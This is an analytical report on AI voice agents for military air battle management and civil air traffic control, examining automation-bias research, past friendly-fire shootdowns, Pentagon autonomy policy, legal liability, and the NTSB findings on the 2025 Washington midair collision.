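Even a monitor with enough time may accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. The most relevant recent evidence comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. The civilians took the test in 2022, and the cadets took the same test in May 2025.

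Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They had seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, they then got an opinion from an adviser presented as either an AI or a human analyst. The adviser could be wrong, and participants could change their answer.

The researchers measured automation bias on the easier pictures, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 percent of these trials, and civilians did so in 9.0 percent. Both percentages are out of all trials with the easier pictures, including those in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the rate at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

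At that rate, a monitor would do fairly well. If one call in 100 is wrong, eight agents will make about ten errors an hour, and a monitor who accepts one in 12 of them will miss slightly less than one an hour. But the cadets had only one picture to look at and no radio traffic to follow. A monitor with eight agents would probably miss more, although a trained battle manager might spot errors better than a cadet.

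Kahn and colleagues also reported that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent, and concluded that people are more likely to dismiss good advice than to accept bad advice. This conclusion looks too strong. The published figures imply that the AI was right in about half of the trials, so cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. More likely, many cadets had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. The researchers counted anyone who didn't switch as having rejected the advice, though they acknowledged that confidence in a first answer could explain some of these cases.

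The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing, while the civilians made almost no distinction. The researchers called the cadets' trust better calibrated. Trusting a tested adviser more would be a good habit if the descriptions were reliable, but in the experiment they had no connection to whether the advice was right. A battle manager who had heard Raft's 99 percent figure might likewise check Starsage less, even without knowing what the figure measured.

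The study could measure only errors in which a person acted on wrong advice. A monitor can also fail to act because the software gave no warning, and this may be the more common error for a monitor. For example, if Starsage leaves a second enemy group out of a picture call, nothing in the call prompts the monitor to look for one.

Better software can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If Starsage improved from one error in 100 calls to one in 1,000, but the person monitoring it went from missing one error in 12 to missing half, uncaught errors would fall from about 8.3 to 5 per 10,000 calls. That is a drop of only 40 percent, although the software would make 90 percent fewer errors.

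The most effective remedies for misplaced trust, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, make users think critically and check the output for themselves. Explanations that are oversimplified or hard to follow can make misplaced trust worse. A monitor's screen could hide Starsage's count of enemy groups until the monitor enters their own. Instructors could also plant wrong calls in training and tell monitors afterward how many they caught.

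Training probably helps too, but the researchers did not claim to have shown what caused the gap between the cadets and the civilians. The cadets knew more about AI and scored 77 percent in practice, against 52 percent for the civilians. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background. But the academy selects its students, and public exposure to AI grew a lot in the three years between the surveys, so training may not explain the whole gap.

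### Two shootdowns with opposite causes

Military crews have made fatal mistakes both by trusting a machine too much and by failing to use what they knew. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly jets that their software had misidentified. On 23 March, the software classified a British Tornado as a missile aimed at the battery's radar, and both crew members died. On 2 April, it classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the pilot died.

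In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. The board found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach made sense against a heavy missile attack, when crews would have had little time to think. But Iraq fired few ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, so even a low rate of classification errors was likely to endanger a friendly crew.

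The 1994 shootdown of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq happened under human control. Two Air Force F-15 pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and killed all 26 people aboard. The crew of an E-3 radar aircraft was controlling the area and had been in contact with the Black Hawks and tracked them that morning. The F-15 pilots reported their radar contacts to the E-3 about eight minutes before they fired, and in that time nobody on the E-3 told them that friendly helicopters were in the area.

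On the E-3, one controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone, and another handled the fighters inside it. The helicopters had stayed on the first controller's frequency after entering the zone, so the fighters couldn't hear them. The crew had the information that could have prevented the attack, but no one connected it with the F-15s' reports and spoke up.

Software like Starsage might have helped in 1994 by comparing every new contact with every known friendly flight. But the helicopters' transponders were set to the wrong code for the zone, and the E-3 sometimes lost track of them among the mountains. A program that discarded old tracks could also have missed them. In 2003, a second program that used the same faulty classification would have made matters worse.

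The accidents suggest that the Patriot crews needed a way to check the software and reason to doubt it, while the E-3 crew needed a clear rule about who had to warn the fighters. A person monitoring Starsage would need a way to check it, reason to doubt it, and clear rules about their duties, including explicit authority to interrupt it without asking anyone.

People can also reject a machine's correct answer. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that answer with a wrong one.

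### Trust, training and permissions

The Air Force therefore needs airmen to trust AI when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, which is harder than raising their confidence. According to Tucker, in *Will airmen trust AI?* (September 2026), getting leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions.

Doctrine for an AI battle manager would have to assign responsibility for the calls the software makes. ALSSA's manual already separates information, recommendations and orders, but it assumes that a person is responsible for each. Permissions would define which of these the software may issue and who may silence it. For example, a commander could allow Starsage to give picture calls and recommend a commit, but reserve the order to commit for a human.

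Training has to cover the particular system as well as AI in general. The Air Force was finalizing material to teach all its personnel basic AI literacy, according to Aviation A2Z's *US Air Force launches AI training program for all airmen* (May 2026). That training could explain that a fluent answer may be false, but pilots would also need to know how Starsage behaves when it loses a data link. Stassis (2026), in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, reported that former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall has argued for using simulations and exercises to build operators' trust in uncrewed aircraft. The same approach would suit a voice agent if the simulations include failures.

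Joe Chapa, the Air Force's director of innovation, noted that AI systems have become more powerful but harder to explain. According to MeriTalk, he wanted to build trust through leadership, culture and risk management rather than technical transparency alone. Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey preferred narrow uses, which also address this problem because they let operators second-guess the software, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Picture calls suit that approach well because a battle manager can check them by counting the groups on a radar screen.

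Some in industry see close human supervision as temporary. Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the defense company Epirus, told a conference panel on drone defense that humans would begin "in the loop" but eventually start the process and then stay outside it. He reasoned that drones can arrive in large numbers and leave only seconds to respond (Barrett, 2026, *‘It’s not science fiction’*). An air battle can be just as fast, but it involves more friendly aircraft and more decisions that depend on context, so the case for removing the human supervisor is weaker.

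### Whether the Pentagon's weapons directive applies

The Pentagon's main policy on AI and the use of force is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Its January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them.

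According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision added a full-page flowchart and a working group to help officials work through the rules, but no major new limits. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) likewise describes the revision as a clarification and not a substantial change. Kahn is also the lead author of the cadet study.

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive covers only weapon systems, and it doesn't mention voice agents or AI battle managers. The table gives one reading of how the 2023 text would apply to different versions of the job.

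| What the software does | Who selects the target | Who fires | Likely position under the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a picture call | Pilot | Pilot | Outside it |
| Recommends a target | Pilot | Pilot | Probably outside it |
| Orders a pilot to target a group | Software, unless the pilot refuses | Pilot | Open to dispute |
| Assigns a target to an uncrewed aircraft that fires without further approval | Software | Uncrewed aircraft | Inside it |

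Everything Fox News described in August belongs in the first row. The best argument for leaving such software out of the directive is that the pilot makes the decisions the directive is meant to protect. Radar, Link 16 and human controllers all influence what a pilot shoots at. If influence alone made something a weapon, the directive would have to cover maps and weather forecasts too. Other rules, such as the Pentagon's manual for operational tests of AI, can still require evidence that the software works.

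On the other side, the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that use autonomy to identify targets, rank them and point them out to an operator. An AI battle manager connected to a fighter could do all three. The Pentagon's definition of a weapon system also covers equipment related to the weapon. A pilot who cannot see the enemy may have little basis for a decision except the software's "hostile" label. Excluding the software would then leave the most important judgment out of the review.

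The wider definition that CSIS proposes covers only agents that select and engage targets without further human action, so it would exclude Starsage as long as a pilot decided whether to fire. But CSIS says in the same paper that the scope should include any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which could cover even a picture call and would therefore include Starsage.

A narrower revision might be enough. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for clearer terms within the existing categories. For a battle manager, the revision would need to define when a recommendation becomes target selection. One test could be whether the pilot has independent information and a practical chance to refuse.

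The revision that the White House ordered in June 2026 may not settle the matter for long, because the same memorandum requires a review every year. It also makes commanders accountable "at every level of command" for protecting Americans' civil liberties and privacy, but that passage does not establish who is responsible for a wrong call to a pilot.

If officials made a decision about Starsage, the public might not learn of it. The Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

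Years of UN talks have produced no binding treaty on autonomous weapons. A provisional text from the UN's expert group in May 2025, which Kahn and colleagues quote, calls for measures to detect, correct or reduce automation bias. Software that informs a human pilot would probably be a marginal case under international rules too.

### Who is legally responsible

Whether or not the directive covers Starsage, its users still have duties under the law of war, which the Pentagon's Law of War Manual places on persons, not on weapons. A pilot must take feasible precautions to verify that a target is lawful and must judge in good faith from the information available at the time. A pilot who shoots down an airliner that a system with a good record identified as hostile may have acted lawfully if there was no sign of an error. The pilot's defense would be much weaker if he or she had ignored a civilian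 transponder signal because of the software's identification.

Commanders decide whether to use the system, what authority to give it and how many agents one person monitors. They can be criminally responsible for war crimes by their forces if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps. Not every accident is a crime under that standard, but a commander who kept using Starsage after reports that it had labeled airliners "hostile" would be harder to defend than one who relied on a demanding trial and stopped using it after the first such error.

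Kahn and colleagues also argue that if personnel trust an AI more than its accuracy justifies because standard procedures require it, the resulting mistakes come from a decision by senior leaders, not from an individual's automation bias. The same would be true of mistakes that happened because a commander assigned one person to monitor eight talking agents.

Mistakes that kill friendly forces usually fall under military discipline, because the law of war mainly protects civilians and others whom combatants may not attack. Assigning blame can be difficult even without AI, as the 1994 case shows. The Air Force court-martialed one officer, a member of the E-3's crew, and the court acquitted him. Others received administrative penalties. With an AI battle manager, investigators would also have to establish what audio the software had received, what data it had and which version was running.

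Raft might not have to pay for a fatal error. Under a 1950 Supreme Court decision, *Feres v. United States*, service members generally cannot sue the government for injuries that arise from their service. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the court also gave military contractors a defense against claims over faulty designs. It applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. This defense is easier to apply to a fixed aircraft part than to software that adapts during use, as Raft says Starsage did at its DASH event. Much would depend on the contract and the test records.

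### Keeping a human in the loop

"If it's a life-or-death decision, humans should always be in the loop," Mishra told Fox News. She added that the technology could already make such decisions and that the question was whether to let it.

It is unclear which decisions her rule covers. It clearly covers firing a missile, which would have been a pilot's decision in the August test. But a picture call that leaves out a second enemy group can also get a pilot killed. As Fox News described the test, Starsage gave its picture call without waiting for the battle manager's approval, so a human would have decided whether to fire but only monitored the information behind that decision.

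A company may also have limited power to enforce such a rule after selling its software. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon ordered a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In early 2026 the Pentagon took what the magazine calls unprecedented coercive actions against the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Mishra's remark is a statement of principle, and Raft has not published contract terms that would make it binding.

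Critics also doubt that a human in the loop guarantees human judgment. An article in War on the Rocks argues that if lawyers and compliance officers define trust in military AI, the resulting safeguards are more likely to ensure that someone can take the blame than to help US forces win. Accountability is still useful, because people who expect to answer for a decision have a reason to make it carefully. But the criticism applies to a monitor who must approve a call every few seconds, because that person could take the legal blame for everyone else while having almost no chance to prevent an error.

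Testers can check whether an approver is really deciding by planting wrong calls among the correct ones, under the workload and time pressure of a real mission, and counting how many the approver refuses. If the approver accepts nearly all the planted errors, the software is in effect making the decision. The remedy would be to give the approver fewer agents to monitor, more time or an independent source of data, and to bar the software from making the most dangerous calls until the results improve.

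## Whether it could replace human controllers

To replace an air battle manager, software would have to do the whole job, and the August 2025 test covered only a small part of it. Trials of other AI tools have covered more of the job, mainly planning. The table lists the manager's main tasks and the public evidence that AI has done each one.

| Task | Public evidence that AI has done it |
|---|---|
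| Checking pilots in against the air tasking order | Starsage, August 2025 |
| Announcing the minimum force package | Starsage, August 2025 |
| Giving a picture call about a single group | Starsage, August 2025 |
| Suggesting what to do about a target | DASH 1 and MASH tools |
| Matching weapons to a target | DASH 2 and MASH tools |
| Writing a full course of action | DASH 3 and MASH tools |
| Changing plans when a base closes or weapons run short | Palantir tools, November 2025 Capstone |
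| Describing several groups as they maneuver | None |
| Ordering a commit | None |
| Keeping friendly aircraft apart | None |
| Judging a contact whose identity is unclear | None |
| Settling conflicts between missions | None |

"None" means that no published account describes such a test, though the military or a company may have run one privately. Raft claims more capabilities than the table credits it with. It announced aircraft assignments and tactical control in spring 2025, and its product page also mentions managing aerial refueling tankers. Raft has published no separate score for any of these tasks.

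The untested tasks are harder partly because the data may not contain the answer. Suppose a contact with no transponder signal is flying toward a friendly base. It could be an enemy, or a damaged friendly jet with a dead radio. A battle manager can ask other units whether they are missing anyone, send a fighter to look, or wait. Software could do the same, but it would have to choose how long to wait. At 480 knots, the contact gets 24 nautical miles closer during three minutes of checking, which matters much more if it started 40 miles from the base than 200.

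That choice is also hard to score in a simulation. The organizers know what the aircraft is, but a controller who took time to identify it may have acted correctly even if it turned out to be an enemy.

The Air Force also did not say whether a force could carry out the DASH plans for different problems at the same time. It published the share of plans that were valid, but two plans that need the same tanker at the same moment can each be valid alone.

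### One agent for each pilot

Shared resources are also the main problem with Mishra's argument that one agent per pilot is better than one manager for several pilots. Suppose two fighters, Viper and Cobra, could each attack either of two enemy groups. The table gives the distances in nautical miles.

| | To the north group | To the south group |
|---|---|---|
| Viper | 20 | 25 |
| Cobra | 22 | 60 |

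If each agent chooses the nearest group for its own pilot, both fighters go north and nobody takes on the south group. The agents could follow a rule that the first to claim a group keeps it, but if Viper's agent claims the north group first, Cobra has to fly 60 miles south. A manager looking at both fighters would send Viper south and Cobra north. Viper would fly slightly farther than it would to the north group, but neither fighter would fly more than 25 miles.

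Raft has not explained how its agents would settle such a conflict. A central program could assign targets, tankers and airspace for everyone, while each pilot talks to a personal agent. That would work in this example, but it would bring back the arrangement Mishra criticized, in which one manager serves several pilots, with software as the manager.

A central program would still need commanders to set its priorities. If a rescue helicopter and a strike aircraft both need to cross the same airspace, the program can hold one back, but a commander has to decide which mission matters more. Commanders can write rules for many of these conflicts in advance. A human battle manager could handle the cases the rules don't cover, such as when the strike aircraft has become the only one able to protect the rescue.

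The network may also fail. An agent that loses its data link cannot check whether another agent has just assigned the tanker to another jet. It can hold off assigning the tanker until the link returns, which keeps a pilot who is short of fuel waiting, or assign it anyway and risk sending two jets to a tanker with enough fuel for one.

Some of the best evidence on dividing a controller's work comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation of the January 2025 collision near Washington. Homendy (2026) presented the board's analysis to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. One tower controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters that night, between 7 and 12 aircraft at a time. In the last two minutes before the collision, he and the pilots made 29 transmissions, about one every four seconds. He told investigators he had felt "a little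 overwhelmed" earlier, when he was handling about 10 aircraft. The board concluded that a separate helicopter controller might have given the helicopter crew a more timely and effective warning.

This supports Mishra's point that one controller can have too many aircraft. But some of the tower's controllers thought combining the two positions reduced their workload, because they no longer had to coordinate with a colleague. Software can exchange messages much faster than two people can talk, so coordination should be less of a burden for agents, provided they have a rule for who gives way.

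The tower also had the two crews on separate frequencies, so both could hear the controller but neither could hear the other's replies. The helicopter crew did not hear the airliner's crew accept a different runway, and the airliner's crew did not hear the helicopter crew report its position. The board concluded that the separate frequency reduced pilots' awareness of what was happening around them. Private channels between pilots and their agents would have the same drawback.

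Giving each pilot a separate agent is therefore a promising way to answer questions, especially those about the pilot's own position or fuel. But a person or system has to consider all the pilots together when deciding who gets a target, a tanker or a block of airspace.

### How many battle managers there are

The active-duty Air Force had 1,200 air battle managers on 30 September 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *2026 USAF & USSF Almanac* (2026). They made up about 2 percent of its officers. It also had 2,389 fighter pilots, or about two for every battle manager on paper.

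During a mission, each manager may serve many more pilots than that. Managers also control bombers, tankers and other aircraft, and a post staffed around the clock needs at least three people on eight-hour shifts. The totals leave out the Air National Guard and the Reserve. The almanac also doesn't give the number of battle managers the Air Force needs or the time it takes to train one, so the total alone cannot show a shortage.

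The Pentagon's inspector general reported that a continuing shortage of air traffic control specialists hinders mission readiness. These specialists direct military and civilian aircraft along air routes and at airports, which is a related but different job from battle management, so the finding does not establish a shortage of battle managers.

### The E-3 and its successor

The aircraft that battle managers work from are in short supply. Defense One (2026) reported that the Air Force had only a handful of serviceable E-3s by April 2026, after an Iranian missile attack badly damaged one in March.

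The planned successor is the Boeing E-7 Wedgetail, but the Pentagon has changed its mind about it more than once. In 2024 Boeing won a $2.5 billion contract for two prototypes, the first of 26 planned aircraft. In June 2025 the Pentagon moved to cancel the program. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Kill E-7 Wedgetail Buy* reported that the Pentagon cited delays, rising costs and doubts that the jet could survive modern anti-aircraft weapons. The Pentagon wanted instead to buy five more of the Navy's E-2D radar planes and later rely on satellites.

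Six former Air Force chiefs of staff and nine other retired four-star generals objected. Congress then required the Pentagon to spend $1.1 billion finishing the E-7 prototypes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Relents, Seeks Funds for E-7 Wedgetail*. The Pentagon's first budget request for 2027 still left out the E-7 but included roughly $7 billion for satellites that track moving aircraft.

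In May 2026 the Pentagon reversed its plan to cancel the E-7. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told lawmakers on 20 May that the service was preparing a $1.5 billion amendment to restore the money for 2027, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Asking for $1.5B to Fund E-7 in 2027*. He described a plan for seven aircraft, including the two prototypes, down from the original 26. In *AFA Commends Pentagon for Support of E-7 Wedgetail* (2026), the Air & Space Forces Association welcomed the decision, credited its own lobbying, and argued that cancellation would have left an unacceptable gap.

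Starsage could not fill that gap, because an E-3 carries a radar as well as people, and a voice agent needs tracks to report. Satellites could supply some of the tracks, and battle managers could then work from the ground, with or without AI. A smaller fleet therefore affects where battle managers work more than whether the Air Force needs them. It could make software more attractive if it left fewer trained crews on a mission, but the Air Force has not publicly given this as a reason to adopt Starsage.

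### Assisting or replacing battle managers

The Air Force describes AI as a teammate for battle managers. Ohlund told Henley that the tools improve speed and accuracy while people still make the final decisions. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who serves in an airborne control squadron, was skeptical of the tools at first. "The AI didn't replace us," she said. Capt. Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant, expected AI to free up time for the human side of war.

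These firsthand views are useful, but an Air Force public affairs office published them, and they concern planning tools on a screen. No named battle manager, serving or retired, appears to have published an assessment of Starsage. Raft also markets Starsage as help for battle managers.

Software that only assists can still reduce the number of people needed. Suppose five managers work a shift and spend 40 percent of their time on check-ins and routine picture calls. If software took over all those calls, three people could do the remaining work. If checking the software took a quarter of the time saved, there would be enough work for three and a half people, so the shift would need four.

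Commanders would also have to decide how many people they need when the software fails. If the remaining four could not handle a busy fight without the software, the fifth manager would still be necessary. Managers who rarely give picture calls might also become slower at them, so the Air Force would have to keep training managers in that skill.

### Would it have prevented the Washington collision?

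Mishra's claim that the January 2025 collision "never would have happened" with Raft's technology is about a different kind of controller, the US air traffic controllers of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). "It's just data, and then execution on the data," she told Fox News.

The collision killed all 67 people aboard an American Airlines jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter. About two minutes earlier, the controller had told the helicopter crew that the jet was circling to land on runway 33, but the crew did not hear the word "circling" because of poor reception. The instructor pilot replied that he had the traffic in sight, but the NTSB concluded that he was probably looking at the wrong airplane among several distant lights. The controller then let the crew keep clear of the jet by eye, a practice called visual separation.

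About 20 seconds before impact, the controller asked whether the helicopter crew could see the jet and told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds, and the crew missed the words "pass behind".

The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), includes the blocked call among its 74 findings, as one of several things that reinforced the crew's belief that the jet was no threat. The report's formal statement of the causes and contributing factors does not mention the call.

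| What went wrong | Place in the NTSB's conclusions | What a voice agent could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The helicopter crew missed "circling" and "pass behind" | Findings | Repeat the words, if the radio allowed |
| Neither crew could hear the other's calls | Finding | Pass on the important ones |
| The tower team was overloaded and gave neither crew a safety alert | Cause | Give the alert |
| Controllers and pilots relied too heavily on visual separation | Cause | Tell the crew where to look |
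| The FAA put a helicopter route close to a landing path and did not act on warnings | Cause | Nothing |
| The Army did not make sure pilots knew how wrong their altimeters could be | Cause | Little |
| Alerting equipment in both aircraft had serious limits | Contributing factor | Warn the crews by radio |
| Too many arrivals strained the tower | Contributing factor | Nothing |
| The Army and the FAA had weak safety programs and shared too little data | Contributing factors | Nothing |

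Mishra's claim is most plausible for the overloaded tower. The controller should have told both crews where the other aircraft was and what to do, such as climb or turn. The board concluded that either crew could then have acted immediately to avoid the collision. The busy controller instead asked whether the crew could see the jet, perhaps because that took less mental effort than composing a full alert. Software could compose the alert instantly, however many other aircraft it was handling.

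The tower already had software that detected the conflict, and its alert sounded about six seconds before the controller questioned the helicopter crew. Controllers heard such alerts often, including during 18 of this controller's transmissions in the previous half hour. According to research Homendy cites, an estimated 81 to 87 percent of these alerts are a nuisance. A voice agent that turned every alert into an urgent instruction would mostly send pilots away from nonexistent dangers, and in crowded airspace an unnecessary turn can create a new conflict. The agent would need a much better way to tell which alerts were real.

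A voice agent would have needed a clear radio channel, and when the alert sounded, the controller was busy with another helicopter. Software might have detected that the instructor pilot's reply didn't repeat the instruction to pass behind, but by then only seconds remained. The NTSB recommended equipment that warns controllers or crews when one transmission may have blocked another, which would address the blocked call more directly than a voice agent would.

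The other causes existed long before that night. A helicopter at the route's 200-foot limit over the eastern riverbank would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach to runway 33. The Black Hawk's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, so its crew believed they were under the limit when they collided with the jet at about 278 feet. Investigators analyzed 523 helicopter flights on that part of the route and found that 49 percent went above the limit at some point.

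These figures partly support Mishra's description of the problem. The data existed, including records of 348 occasions between January 2018 and February 2025 when a helicopter and an airplane came within 500 feet of each other on two local routes. But the officials who could move or close the route needed to act on it. No voice agent could have removed that section of the route from the FAA's charts, as the agency did after the accident.

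Equipment in the cockpit might have helped more. The controller did not warn the jet's pilots of a helicopter nearby, but a cockpit system alerted them to traffic about 20 seconds before the collision, contrary to a Fox News report that they got no warning. The system could not give instructions to climb or descend because its designers had turned those off close to the ground. In the NTSB's simulations, a newer system modified to give instructions at lower altitudes cut the risk of a collision by more than 90 percent. Its spoken instructions would also have reached the pilots directly, without using the crowded radio frequency.

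No comparable simulation of Starsage is public, and no published test shows it keeping aircraft apart. A well-designed voice agent might have prevented the collision by giving the alert that the controller did not, but the claim that the collision "never would have happened" goes far beyond the evidence.

### AI in civil air traffic control

The FAA's main AI project in 2026, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories), does a very different job, predicting congestion and recommending changes to schedules and routes. FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) announced the contract with Air Space Intelligence on 22 June and described software that coordinates flights before they depart. The contract is worth $875 million, according to OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), which also reported doubts about whether a tool that helps airline dispatchers could work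 for the whole country.

SMART does not talk to pilots or keep their aircraft apart. *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) quotes one participant as saying that the FAA's effort was not focused on "safety critical functions". Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy rejected the idea of replacing controllers, saying "The answer to that is hell no" (CBS News, *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*).

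SMART could still help with part of what went wrong near Washington. The NTSB found that too many arrivals and bunched airline schedules had strained the tower, and software that spreads flights out could give controllers fewer aircraft to handle at once. However, the FAA also wants SMART to increase airspace capacity, and if airlines use that capacity to add flights, controllers may be as busy as before.

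The software went into use over Washington on 21 September 2026. By mid-November it had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes, according to Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), relaying an Ars Technica report. That is only three or four flights a day, and the figures measure delays, not safety.

Lawmakers had asked the FAA to pause the Washington rollout of SMART, but the agency extended it to the airspace of all 22 US en route centers, which handle aircraft between airports (Pope (2026), *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route*). House Democrats then asked for details of its safety testing, staff training and oversight (Ryan (2026), *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*). A voice agent that told airline pilots to turn or climb would need much stronger evidence of safety than software that suggests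 a reroute, because a pilot might have only seconds to notice a mistake.
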